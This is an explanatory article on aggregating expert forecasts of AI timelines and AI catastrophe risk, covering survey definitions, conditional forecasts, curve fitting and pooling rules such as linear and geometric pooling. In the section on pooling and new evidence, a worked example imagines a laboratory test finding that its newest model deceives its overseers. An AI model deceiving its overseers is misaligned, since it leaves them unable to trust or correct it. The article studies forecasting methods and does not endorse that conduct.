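# Combining expert estimates about AI into a single range

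## What does a combined range of expert estimates say?

A combined range of expert estimates is an interval, usually of years or probabilities, derived from several people's forecasts of the same event. Most such forecasts about AI concern either the arrival of very capable systems or a catastrophe those systems might cause. Arrival forecasts mostly refer to transformative AI, which would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across most cognitive work. The exact criteria differ between sources. Catastrophe forecasts give a probability of human extinction or something about as bad.

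Published estimates of when AGI will arrive differ widely. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a career-advice charity, compared the years by which five groups gave AGI a 25% chance of having arrived. The year was 2026 for leaders of AI companies, 2027 for users of the forecasting site Metaculus, about 2029 for a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety, about 2032 for published AI researchers, and 2047 for a panel of superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). The groups answered at different times between 2022 and January 2025, and not all used the same definition of AGI. An "experts' range" that summarizes these estimates can mean several different things.

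### The estimate record

A combined range is built from estimate records, each of which lists one published estimate's value, the date the forecaster made it, its source and any confidence the forecaster stated. A forecast may be made long before it is published. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, collected the answers to its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. The survey's headline estimate, a 50% chance by 2042 that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, therefore belongs in a record dated December 2024.

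The value can be a single year or number, a probability by a stated year, or a set of quantiles. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an invitation to a public forecasting survey, defines its group forecast as the median of each forecaster's median, which is a single number without a range. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% probability, and the median superforecaster 70%, to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of a forecaster's probability lies. The February 2026 Metaculus forecast that 80,000 Hours cites has two quantiles, 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033.

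The fullest form is a cumulative curve, which gives for each year the probability that the event has happened by then. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, recommends building such curves because a few separate answers are less informative. But few forecasters draw one themselves. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked each respondent in 2023 for three pairs of a year and a probability, then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to the three points. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the same data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and pointed out that a gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two points exactly but not three. The respondents never saw the curves. A full curve in a record may therefore include much that the forecaster never stated.

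Some estimates also depend on a condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median year for AGI is 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Reporting 2050 without this condition makes the experts' forecast seem more confident than it was.

### Five invented forecasters

Suppose five people, A to E, forecast the year in which AI first passes some agreed test. Each gives a 25%, 50% and 75% quantile. The 50% quantile is the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have passed the test. The interval from the 25% to the 75% quantile is the interquartile range.

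| Forecaster | 25% quantile | Median | 75% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2029 | 2031 | 2036 |
| B | 2032 | 2036 | 2046 |
| C | 2034 | 2042 | 2058 |
| D | 2038 | 2050 | 2070 |
| E | 2050 | 2070 | 2100 |

The table below shows the same forecasts as points on five cumulative curves. Each entry is the probability that AI has passed the test by the year at the top of its column, and the last row is the unweighted average of the five.

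| Forecaster | 2033 | 2036 | 2042 | 2050 | 2064 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| E | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Average | 25% | 37% | 50% | 62% | 75% |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. For 2036, A's 75% is odds of 3, B's 50% is odds of 1, and D's 20% is odds of 0.25. Odds matter most for small risks. A 1% chance of extinction is less than one percentage point higher than a 0.1% chance, but its odds are about ten times as high.

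The tables don't show who is right, or even who is good at forecasting. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If D gives 20% to each of a hundred different events and about twenty occur, D is well calibrated at that level. Similarly, a calibrated forecaster's interquartile ranges contain the true answer about half the time. Checking calibration therefore takes many forecasts with known outcomes, but AI will pass the test for the first time only once. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that real experts have no track record on AGI in particular.

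### Three ranges from the same answers

A compiler could now publish any of three ranges for these five people, and could describe each, loosely, as what the experts expect.

One combined range is the spread of the forecasters' medians. The five medians run from 2031 to 2070, and the middle half of them from 2036 to 2050, a span of 14 years. This range measures between-forecaster disagreement, or how much people's central answers differ, but not how unsure each person is.

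The typical forecaster's own interval is wider, at 24 years. It runs from 2034, the median of the five 25% quantiles, to 2058, the median of the five 75% quantiles. (This matches C's interval here, but in general it need not match anyone's.) It measures within-forecaster uncertainty, the spread a single forecaster gives their own answer, and it would stay the same if E moved every date back by a century.

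The interval of the averaged distribution comes from the bottom row of the second table, the linear pool. A linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities, and here the weights are equal. The averaged curve reaches 25% in 2033 and 75% in 2064, so this range covers 31 years. It reflects both the disagreement among forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty. It is the only one of the three ranges that gives the group's probabilities for the date itself, provided the compiler accepts weighting every forecaster equally.

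All three ranges are centred on 2042, so a reader who looks only at the central year can't tell them apart. Someone who mistakes the spread of the medians for a forecast will think that AI has a 50% chance of arriving between 2036 and 2050. On the averaged curve, that chance is 25% (62% by 2050 minus 37% by 2036).

Two extreme cases show how the three ranges differ. If all five forecasters are practically certain of their own medians, the typical interval shrinks to almost nothing, while the medians stay where they were. The averaged curve then rises in five steps of 20 points, crossing 25% in 2036 and 75% in 2050, so its interval equals the spread of the medians. If all five instead hold C's forecast, the spread of the medians is zero, and the other two ranges both run from 2034 to 2058. The medians can therefore be close together even when every forecaster is very uncertain.

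Grace and colleagues drew a 95% confidence interval around their averaged curves for 2022 and 2023. The 2023 band is narrower, which they attribute to the larger sample (2,778 respondents against 738) and not to closer agreement among respondents. The band measures how precisely the survey estimated the average answer, so with enough respondents it would shrink to a line even if they disagreed widely.

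Adamczewski recommends that summaries report uncertainty and disagreement separately, and his wording for the 2023 survey is a useful model. He writes that the median expert sees a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, but that the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. He admits that this is still a simplification, because no expert directly answered a question about 2048 or 2103.

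### Where the estimates come from

Surveys of researchers include the most people. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, in addition to its own 1,580. These people know the technology, but Grace and colleagues caution that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. They also aren't a representative sample of everyone who works on AI. About 10% of those invited replied to the 2024 survey, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts found addresses.

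A standing panel questions the same people repeatedly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 264 members, a mix of experts and superforecasters, answered a question about AI's effect on society in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. Any change in their average came from people changing their minds. In a survey with new respondents each time, part of any change may come from the different respondents.

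Forecasting platforms and prediction markets let participants revise their estimates at any time and reward accuracy with points or money. Sarma and colleagues say they react quickly to news and are well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions. Questions about AGI are neither short-term nor well specified. Real-money bets on a distant date tie up the bettor's capital for years, and a platform must replace "AGI" with a test that a referee can check, which is often easier to meet than AGI itself.

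Explicit models derive a date from stated assumptions. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, compared projected computing power with estimates of what the human brain uses and arrived at a median of around 2050. A critic can inspect every assumption, which is hardly possible with a survey answer, but Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to the biological inputs can shift the result by decades. Epoch AI, a research institute, sorted the timelines it weighed into model-based and judgment-based ones. It asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this problem.

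The last source is statements by individuals in essays, interviews and posts, which are often hard to turn into a record. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of current language models, wrote in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and could take much longer. That suggests the rough shape of a distribution but gives no probabilities. Company leaders have tended to name early dates. 80,000 Hours grants that these leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but adds that they have reason to talk up their work when they raise funds.

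### Why combine them, and what a compiler has to choose

The usual argument for combining estimates is that their errors partly cancel. This happens when some estimates are too early and others too late, but averaging doesn't remove an error that every forecaster shares. The five forecasters' medians average about 2046. If AI passes the test in 2045, the forecasters miss by 14, 9, 3, 5 and 25 years, or 11 on average, while the averaged date misses by less than one. If AI passes in 2030 instead, all five medians are too late, and the averaged date misses by almost 16 years, exactly as much as the forecasters do on average.

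Shared errors are a real concern when combining forecasts about AI. In surveys by Grace and colleagues, researchers' combined forecast for when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. A shift of 13 years in little more than one suggests that many researchers had been missing the same thing, and averaging the 2022 answers could not have revealed it.

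The other argument is practical. An agency deciding whether to pay for a precaution that is useful only if AI arrives by 2036 needs one probability to weigh against the cost. The averaged curve gives 37%, while the five separate estimates range from 10% to 75%. Sarma and colleagues, however, advise against treating each forecast as an independent data point for an average. They would rather have planners understand the views of technical change behind the forecasts and test their plans against several of them. 80,000 Hours take a middle course. Their reviewer puts some weight on every group and concludes, without giving a single figure, that experts regard AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility while many expect it much later.

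Combining estimates into a single figure involves choices that the figure doesn't show. From the 2023 survey answers, Grace and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of all tasks being automated by 2047. Adamczewski merged the questions about tasks and occupations, took medians where they had taken means, and got 2073 instead. The choice between mean and median also affects estimates of risk. Portfolio reports that when researchers surveyed in 2024 gave their chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%.

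The compiler first decides which records answer the same question and what to do with those that don't. The next choices are a rule for averaging several probabilities of one event and a rule for averaging several dates, which also determines how wide the result will be. The records may deserve unequal weights because of their authors' past accuracy, their stated confidence or the evidence they share. Old records may need to be corrected or dropped. The compiler can then test how much each choice changed the answer, but must still decide whether the underlying views are too opposed for one number to represent. If they are, it may be better to print the estimates side by side.

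## Do the estimates answer the same question?

Four medians often come up in discussions of how soon AI will match human workers: 2033, from Metaculus in February 2026; 2047 and 2116, both from the 2023 survey of AI researchers; and 2050, from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in spring 2026. Their average, about 2061, is not a forecast of any single event, because each median is for a different event and the LEAP median also depends on a condition. Before averaging, anyone combining estimates therefore has to read the question behind each one, convert any conditional answer, and check what kind of number the answer is.

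### Five definitions

| Term | Used in | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | AI researcher survey | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labor | AI researcher survey | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AGI | Metaculus | One system passes a fixed set of tests: a long conversation with expert judges, exam questions, programming problems and the assembly of a model car |
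| AGI | LEAP | A commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | An AI can do all the coding at a company developing AGI, replacing its whole coding staff |

These definitions can't be ranked from easiest to hardest to meet. An AI that did all office work better than the best professionals, at three times the cost of human staff, would count as AGI in LEAP once it was on sale. It would not count as HLMI, because it costs more than people and can't do physical work such as mending a roof. If a laboratory had cheap machines that could do everything, including physical work, but sold none of them, they would count as HLMI, since Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility and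 not adoption. They would not count as AGI in LEAP, which requires a commercial product.

The Metaculus test includes one physical task, but a system could pass the whole test and still be unable to replace an accountant or a nurse. The automated coder needs no skill outside software, so a forecaster can expect it years before any of the other four events. Grace and colleagues raise a similar problem with transformative AI, whose arrival other forecasters have estimated. They say an AI might transform the economy without being general.

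Even a single publication can contain two definitions of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the 2026 results sets out the criteria in the table above, but a footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a field is harder to beat than someone at the 90th percentile. The full criteria are safer to record, because the institute presents them as the definition it used in the question.

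A forecast of one event can still constrain a forecast of another. If machines could do every task, they could also do all the coding at an AI company, so a consistent forecaster must give the automated coder at least as high a probability as HLMI by any given year. Someone who gives HLMI a 30% chance by 2040 must give the automated coder at least 30% by then. This rule sets no upper limit, and it applies only within one person's beliefs, so one group's HLMI forecast doesn't constrain another group's forecast for the automated coder. To turn a coder date into an HLMI date, the compiler has to add an estimate of the delay between them, which is itself a forecast.

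### How wording moves the answer

The survey's two medians are hard to reconcile. Grace and colleagues report medians of 2047 for HLMI, from 1,714 answers, and 2116 for full automation of labor, from 774. The dates for a 10% chance were closer together, at 2027 and 2037. An occupation is either one complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. A consistent forecaster would therefore expect full automation no later than HLMI, or very soon after it. In the survey's combined answers it comes 69 years later, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

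Respondents were assigned questions at random, so differences between the people probably don't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it, but they point to two differences in presentation. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. And before estimating when all labor would be automated, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be, and to name an existing occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about those hard cases may have led them to give later dates.

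The researchers also asked less directly, using two questions: how long respondents had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. At a constant rate of progress, the median answer implied 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This supports the HLMI answer only a little, because nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

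A second experiment in the survey changed only the form of the question. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability that a milestone was feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that the milestone would be feasible within fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI.

| What respondents supplied | Time to a 50% chance of HLMI | Calendar year |
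|---|---|---|
| Years, for fixed probabilities | 17 years | 2040 |
| Probabilities, for fixed periods | 34 years | 2057 |
| Both groups combined | 24 years | 2047 |

The headline year of 2047 therefore depends partly on the even split between the two forms of answer. If everyone had answered in the same form, the survey would probably have produced 2040 or 2057, depending on which form it was. The earlier surveys had the same bias toward later dates from people who supplied probabilities.

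Grace and colleagues accept that such effects count against the accuracy of their combined forecasts. They also cite a more extreme case, a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they were given the odds of some rare events as examples. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, because they are used to numbers and know the subject. But a difference that large would overwhelm any effect of the averaging rule, so a record of a small risk estimate should include the exact wording of the question and any examples that respondents saw. It should also include the time limit, since one of the survey's extinction questions covered the next 100 years and another had no limit.

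Neither form of the timeline question is known to be the right one, but a compiler can still compare estimates that use the same form. LEAP's 2050 is a year given for a stated probability, so the most comparable figure in the researcher survey is 2040, not 2047. That makes the gap ten years instead of three. Some of that difference may come from the definitions, and some from LEAP's condition.

### Converting a conditional forecast

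LEAP panelists answered the AGI question in two parts. They first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which this would happen, assuming it does. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave a probability of 80%. For the year, it reported a median of 2050, a 25% quantile of 2039 and a 75% quantile of 2065.

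To remove the condition, multiply each conditional probability by the chance that the condition holds:

P(agreement by year *t*) = P(agreement before 2100) × P(agreement by year *t*, given agreement before 2100)

For 2050 this is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, so the implied chance of agreement by then is 40%.

| By | Assuming agreement before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
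| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year in which the right-hand column reaches 50%. It must lie between 2050 and 2065, whatever the shape of the curve between those years. It corresponds to 62.5% on the conditional curve (0.50 divided by 0.80), which is halfway between the known points at 50% and 75%, so a straight line between them puts the median in 2057 or 2058. The 25% quantile moves less, from 2039 to about 2042. The 75% quantile corresponds to 93.75% on the conditional curve, which the published answers place only somewhere between 2065 and 2100.

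Removing the condition moves the median seven or eight years later and makes the range much wider. The effect grows as the probability of AGI before 2100 falls. If the median expert had put that probability at only 45%, there would be no unconditional median before 2100, even with the same conditional median of 2050. The median superforecaster also gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2047.

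All of these results are approximate, because 80% and 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers. The expert in the middle of one set need not be in the middle of the other. Three invented forecasters show how much this can matter:

| Forecaster | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| G | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| H | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 32% |

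Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the forecasters' own probabilities is 32%. With other answers, the product could be too low instead. Multiplying the two averages also gives too low a figure if the people who are most confident of AGI expect it soonest. Converting each person's answers before combining them avoids these errors, but it requires the individual responses. When only group figures are available, the result can fairly be described as "about 40%", but "40.0%" would imply too much precision.

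Some conditions have no stated probability. Respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, but they were not asked how likely such a disruption was. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance of a disruption that rules out HLMI before 2047 could reduce the 50% to 45%. That 10% is the reader's own estimate, so a compiler should either state the condition with the original estimate or show the adjustment separately.

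### Fitting a curve to a few points

The gamma distribution, which Grace and colleagues fitted to each respondent's three points, is a family of smooth curves for waiting times. At *t* years after the forecast, the probability density is proportional to

*t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*)

The number *k* sets the shape of the curve. When *k* is above 1, the chance of arrival in a given year rises to a peak and then declines. The number *θ* stretches or compresses the curve in time. Adding up the density from zero to *t* gives the cumulative probability. Fitting the curve means finding the values of *k* and *θ* that bring the cumulative curve closest to the points the forecaster stated.

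Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of passing some test within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 100 years. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.9 passes almost exactly through the first two points. But it reaches 90% after only 53 years, and it gives less than a 1% chance that AI will take more than a century, compared with the forecaster's 10%.

The compiler can instead spread the error over all three points. When *k* is 1, the cumulative curve is 1 − e^(−*t*/*θ*). With *θ* set to 33 years, it gives about 14%, 45% and 95% at the three dates. The curve is now closer to the forecaster's answer for the distant future, but the median has moved from 20 years to 23, and the curve doesn't exactly match any of the three answers.

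If the forecaster had given only the first two points, the gamma curve would match them, but so would curves from other families. One is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. A log-normal through the same two points reaches 90% after 80 years, compared with 53 for the gamma. The forecaster expressed no preference between the two, so the 27-year difference comes entirely from the compiler's choice of family.

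Every gamma curve also approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent a belief that there is a 20% chance the event will never happen. Grace and colleagues entered answers such as "never" as 100,000,000 years, and report that the exact number made no difference to their analysis. This keeps the respondent in the sample, but the fitted curve still approaches 100%.

The mismatch is small for the LEAP answers. Counting from 2026, a gamma curve with *k* = 2 and *θ* = 14.3 comes within two percentage points of all three conditional quantiles. But it leaves a 3% to 4% chance that agreement comes after 2100, while those quantiles are conditional on agreement before then. The compiler therefore has to cut the curve off at 2100 and rescale it before multiplying by 80%.

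A fitted curve is most reliable between the points the forecaster stated, where any reasonable family of curves gives similar values. Beyond the last point, the values depend mostly on which family was chosen. An estimate record should therefore keep the original answers next to the fitted curve, so that later readers can try another family or use only what the forecaster said.

### When a percentage is not a probability

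*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), LEAP's first report, uses percentages for three different kinds of estimate. The median expert forecasts that AI will assist with 18% of work hours in the United States in 2030, which is a quantity. The median expert also gives a 60% probability that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. The report also states that 23% of experts expect AI to have saturated FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. This is the share of experts whose median forecast was a score of at least 90%, so recording it as a 23% chance of saturation would be a mistake.

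The original report made a mistake of this kind with another 23%. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at that time, that each description best matched actual progress. The researchers averaged the answers instead of taking medians because the three percentages had to add up to 100, and got 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues first presented these as the average expert's "23% chance" of rapid progress and "28% chance" of slow progress.

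Readers soon objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. If LEAP scored answers by their squared error, her best answer would be the average share she expects, which is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. If it scored them by absolute error, her best answer would be 10%, the share she thinks most likely. Neither answer equals the 20% chance she gives rapid progress. A colleague who is certain that 26% of the panel will choose "rapid" would also answer 26%.

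One of the researchers defended the indirect question. People may still disagree in 2030 about which description came true, but LEAP will be able to score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes. That is a good reason to ask about the panel, but the answers still aren't probabilities that a description will come true. By early December 2025 the team had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid description.

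We can't tell from the correction how each respondent understood the question. The descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster later said he had answered as if the question were about his own probability. Others probably did the same, so the 23% may mix two kinds of answer and is best left out of any average of probabilities.

The descriptions cause another problem. Murphy and colleagues summarize the slow option as progress levelling off close to 2025 capabilities, but its full text has AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots loading dishwashers in some homes. No option described less progress, so a panelist who expected almost none had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. The 28% therefore combines expectations of stagnation with expectations of considerable change.

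LEAP's 2026 AGI question also depends on the panel's judgment of whether AGI has arrived, but respondents gave a probability that more than half of the panelists will agree that it has, so the 80% can go into a calculation like the one above. It is still a probability of agreement, and the panel may agree late or be mistaken. An expert who expects AGI in 2048 and thinks colleagues will need two years to accept it would answer 2050. Treating that answer as an arrival date assumes that the panel will recognize AGI promptly and correctly.

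## How should several probabilities of one event be averaged?

Suppose five people understand a question in the same way and estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction before 2100. Their answers are 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Applied to these invented answers, four common averaging rules give results ranging from 0.1% to 12%.

### Four rules

The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

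*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

The weights *w* are non-negative and add up to 1. With equal weights, the pool is the ordinary mean, 12.2%. Ten of those 12.2 percentage points come from the person who answered 50%, two from the person who answered 10%, and about 0.2 from the other three people combined.

The median is the middle answer, here 1%. The other four answers affect it only by being above or below the middle.

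The geometric mean of odds multiplies the forecasters' odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability:

*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), then *p* = *o* / (1 + *o*)

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result and makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

| Estimate | Odds | Logarithm of the odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |
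| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.00 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.00 |
| Average | 1 to 98 | −1.99 |

Odds of 1 to 98 are a probability of 1.0%, which nearly equals the median only because the five answers are almost evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale.

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves gives 0.87% for extinction and 85% for survival, which don't add up to 100%. Dividing each figure by their sum fixes this and gives 1.0% for extinction again. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024), a philosophical survey of such rules, includes the same rescaling in its definition of geometric pooling, so that the group's probabilities add up to 100% for any number of outcomes.

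Extremizing is an adjustment that can follow any of the other rules. It raises the combined odds to a power *d*:

*o*(extremized) = *o*^*d*

A *d* above 1 moves the probability further from 50%. A *d* of 1.5 turns the geometric mean of 1.0% into 0.10%, and a *d* of 2.5 turns it into 0.001%.

Changing one answer at a time shows which forecasters each rule responds to:

| Rule | Original five | Lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | Highest answer rises to 90% |
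|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 12.2% | 12.2% | 20.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| The same, extremized by 1.5 | 0.10% | 0.03% | 0.20% |

The choice of rule matters much less for probabilities nearer 50%. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of three epidemiologists who put the probability of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The linear pool is 50% and the geometric pool is 49%. In simulated groups of ten forecasters, the two rules usually differed by no more than three percentage points when the individual answers lay between about 10% and 90%. When the answers ranged from about 0.7% to 99.2%, the gap could reach 18 points. Estimates of extinction risk are often so small that the choice of rule matters a great deal.

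### Keeping probabilities consistent

Two people, L and M, might agree that the chance of extinction from AI is 10% but disagree about the cause. L gives 9% to an AI that escapes human control and 1% to people misusing AI, while M gives 1% to escape and 9% to misuse. The linear pool, which averages their estimates, is 5% for each cause and 10% for extinction, so the probabilities of the two causes still add up to the total.

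The geometric means for the three outcomes (escape, misuse and survival) are 3%, 3% and 90%. A geometric pool rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives a little over 3% for each cause and 6.25% for extinction. If the compiler had asked only about extinction and survival, the geometric pool would have given 10% for extinction. The result therefore depends on how finely the question divides the possibilities, even when everyone agrees on the total probability of extinction.

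Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem that explains why the linear pool avoids this. Linear pools are the only rules that both keep any probability everyone agrees on and derive the group's probability for an event only from the members' probabilities for that event.

When a question has more than two possible outcomes, the median probabilities may not add up to 100%. For example, three people might estimate the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress. If the first gives 60%, 30% and 10%, the second 10%, 60% and 30%, and the third 30%, 10% and 60%, the median for each scenario is 30%, and the three medians add up to 90%. This is why LEAP's researchers averaged the answers to their scenario question. This can't happen with a yes-or-no question, because the median chance of extinction and the median chance of survival always add up to 100%.

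### Pooling and new evidence

The linear pool fits less well with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities on new evidence. Suppose J and K are estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe while a laboratory prepares to test whether its newest model deceives its overseers. J thinks there is an 80% chance that the test will find deception, and K thinks there is a 20% chance. If it finds deception, J will put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and K will put it at 10%. The test then finds deception.

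If a compiler waits for both people to revise their views after the test and then takes the mean, the result is 30%. Pooling their views before the test and then applying Bayes' rule gives 42%, because the pooled chance of deception is 50% and the pooled chance of deception and catastrophe together is 21% (the mean of J's 40% and K's 2%). Geometric pooling gives 25% in either order. Elkin and Pettigrew call getting the same result in either order external Bayesianity. A linear pool is guaranteed to have this property only if one person gets all the weight.

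But they doubt that the property is worth having. J gave the result a higher probability than K did, so J arguably deserves more weight after the test. A linear pool gives exactly 42% if J's weight rises to 80% and K's falls to 20%, in proportion to the probability each gave to the result. Geometric pooling gives the same answer whether the pooling comes before or after the test because it keeps the weights equal, which treats the test as no evidence about J's and K's judgment.

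Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, make a stronger argument for the geometric rule. They consider people who start from identical probabilities and know what kinds of things the others could learn. Each person privately learns something true, applies Bayes' rule and announces a probability for every possible state of the world. Baccelli and Stewart prove that geometric pooling of these announcements always gives the probabilities someone would hold after learning everything the group knows, and that no other rule does. The linear pool gives those probabilities only when everyone has learned the same thing.

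One of their examples has four equally likely states. One person learns that the true state is 1, 2 or 3, and another learns that it is 1 or 4. Together they know that it is 1. The first person would give a 67% probability that the state is 1 or 3, and the second would give 50%, so the linear pool would be 58%. Geometric pooling gives probability zero to every state that either person has ruled out. Only state 1 is left, so the geometric pool gives the correct answer of 100%.

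This result offers little support for applying the geometric mean of odds to five extinction estimates. If the two people had reported only their 67% and 50%, the geometric mean of odds would have been 59%, hardly better than the ordinary mean. Geometric pooling succeeded because it used information about which states each person had excluded, which a survey that asks for one probability doesn't collect. People who disagree about extinction also probably differ in their starting assumptions, not just in what they have learned. Baccelli and Stewart partly relax their assumptions and find that geometric pooling keeps an advantage, with several qualifications.

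The mean and the geometric mean of odds also suit different ways of penalizing errors. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 10% and another gives it 50%. Someone who picks one of these forecasts at random has an expected squared error of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. The mean, 30%, lowers both figures by 0.04, and no other forecast guarantees a larger improvement. The logarithmic score instead penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The geometric mean of odds, 25%, guarantees the largest improvement under that score. If the event happens, forecasts of 0.01% and 1% have nearly the same squared error but very different logarithmic scores. A compiler who cares about the difference between one chance in 10,000 and one in 100 therefore has some reason to prefer the geometric mean.

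### Reasons to extremize

Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% confident that a dose is right and then learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. The colleague's agreement should presumably make the doctor more confident. But the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all lie between 96% and 97%, so each would make the doctor slightly less confident. Extremizing can produce a combined probability above 97%.

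In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute the need for this to two effects. One is random error near the ends of the probability scale. Suppose the best estimate of a risk is 1%, but random errors lead three forecasters to give 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The upward error adds nine percentage points and the downward error removes less than one, so the mean is 3.7%. Random error thus pushes the mean towards 50%. It doesn't affect the median in this way, and Baron and colleagues suggest that the same is true of the average of the logarithms of the odds.

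The other effect remains under all three rules. Each forecaster knows only part of the available evidence, so each sensibly gives a less extreme probability. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each then finds separate, independent evidence that raises their probability to 80%, or odds of 4. Someone with both pieces of evidence would have odds of 4 × 4 = 16, or 94%. Every average of the two forecasts is 80%, but extremizing with a factor of 2 gives the correct 94%. If both people had found the same evidence, 80% would already be correct and extremizing would make it worse.

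The right factor therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which a compiler rarely knows. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) sets out a statistical model of this effect and notes that even people who study the same articles may use different parts of them.

In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) look for a factor that works without detailed knowledge of what each forecaster knows. They imagine an opponent who distributes the information among the forecasters to make the chosen averaging rule perform as badly as possible, then measure how close the result comes to the estimate of someone who has all the information. If the opponent is unrestricted, no rule can guarantee a better result than picking a forecaster at random.

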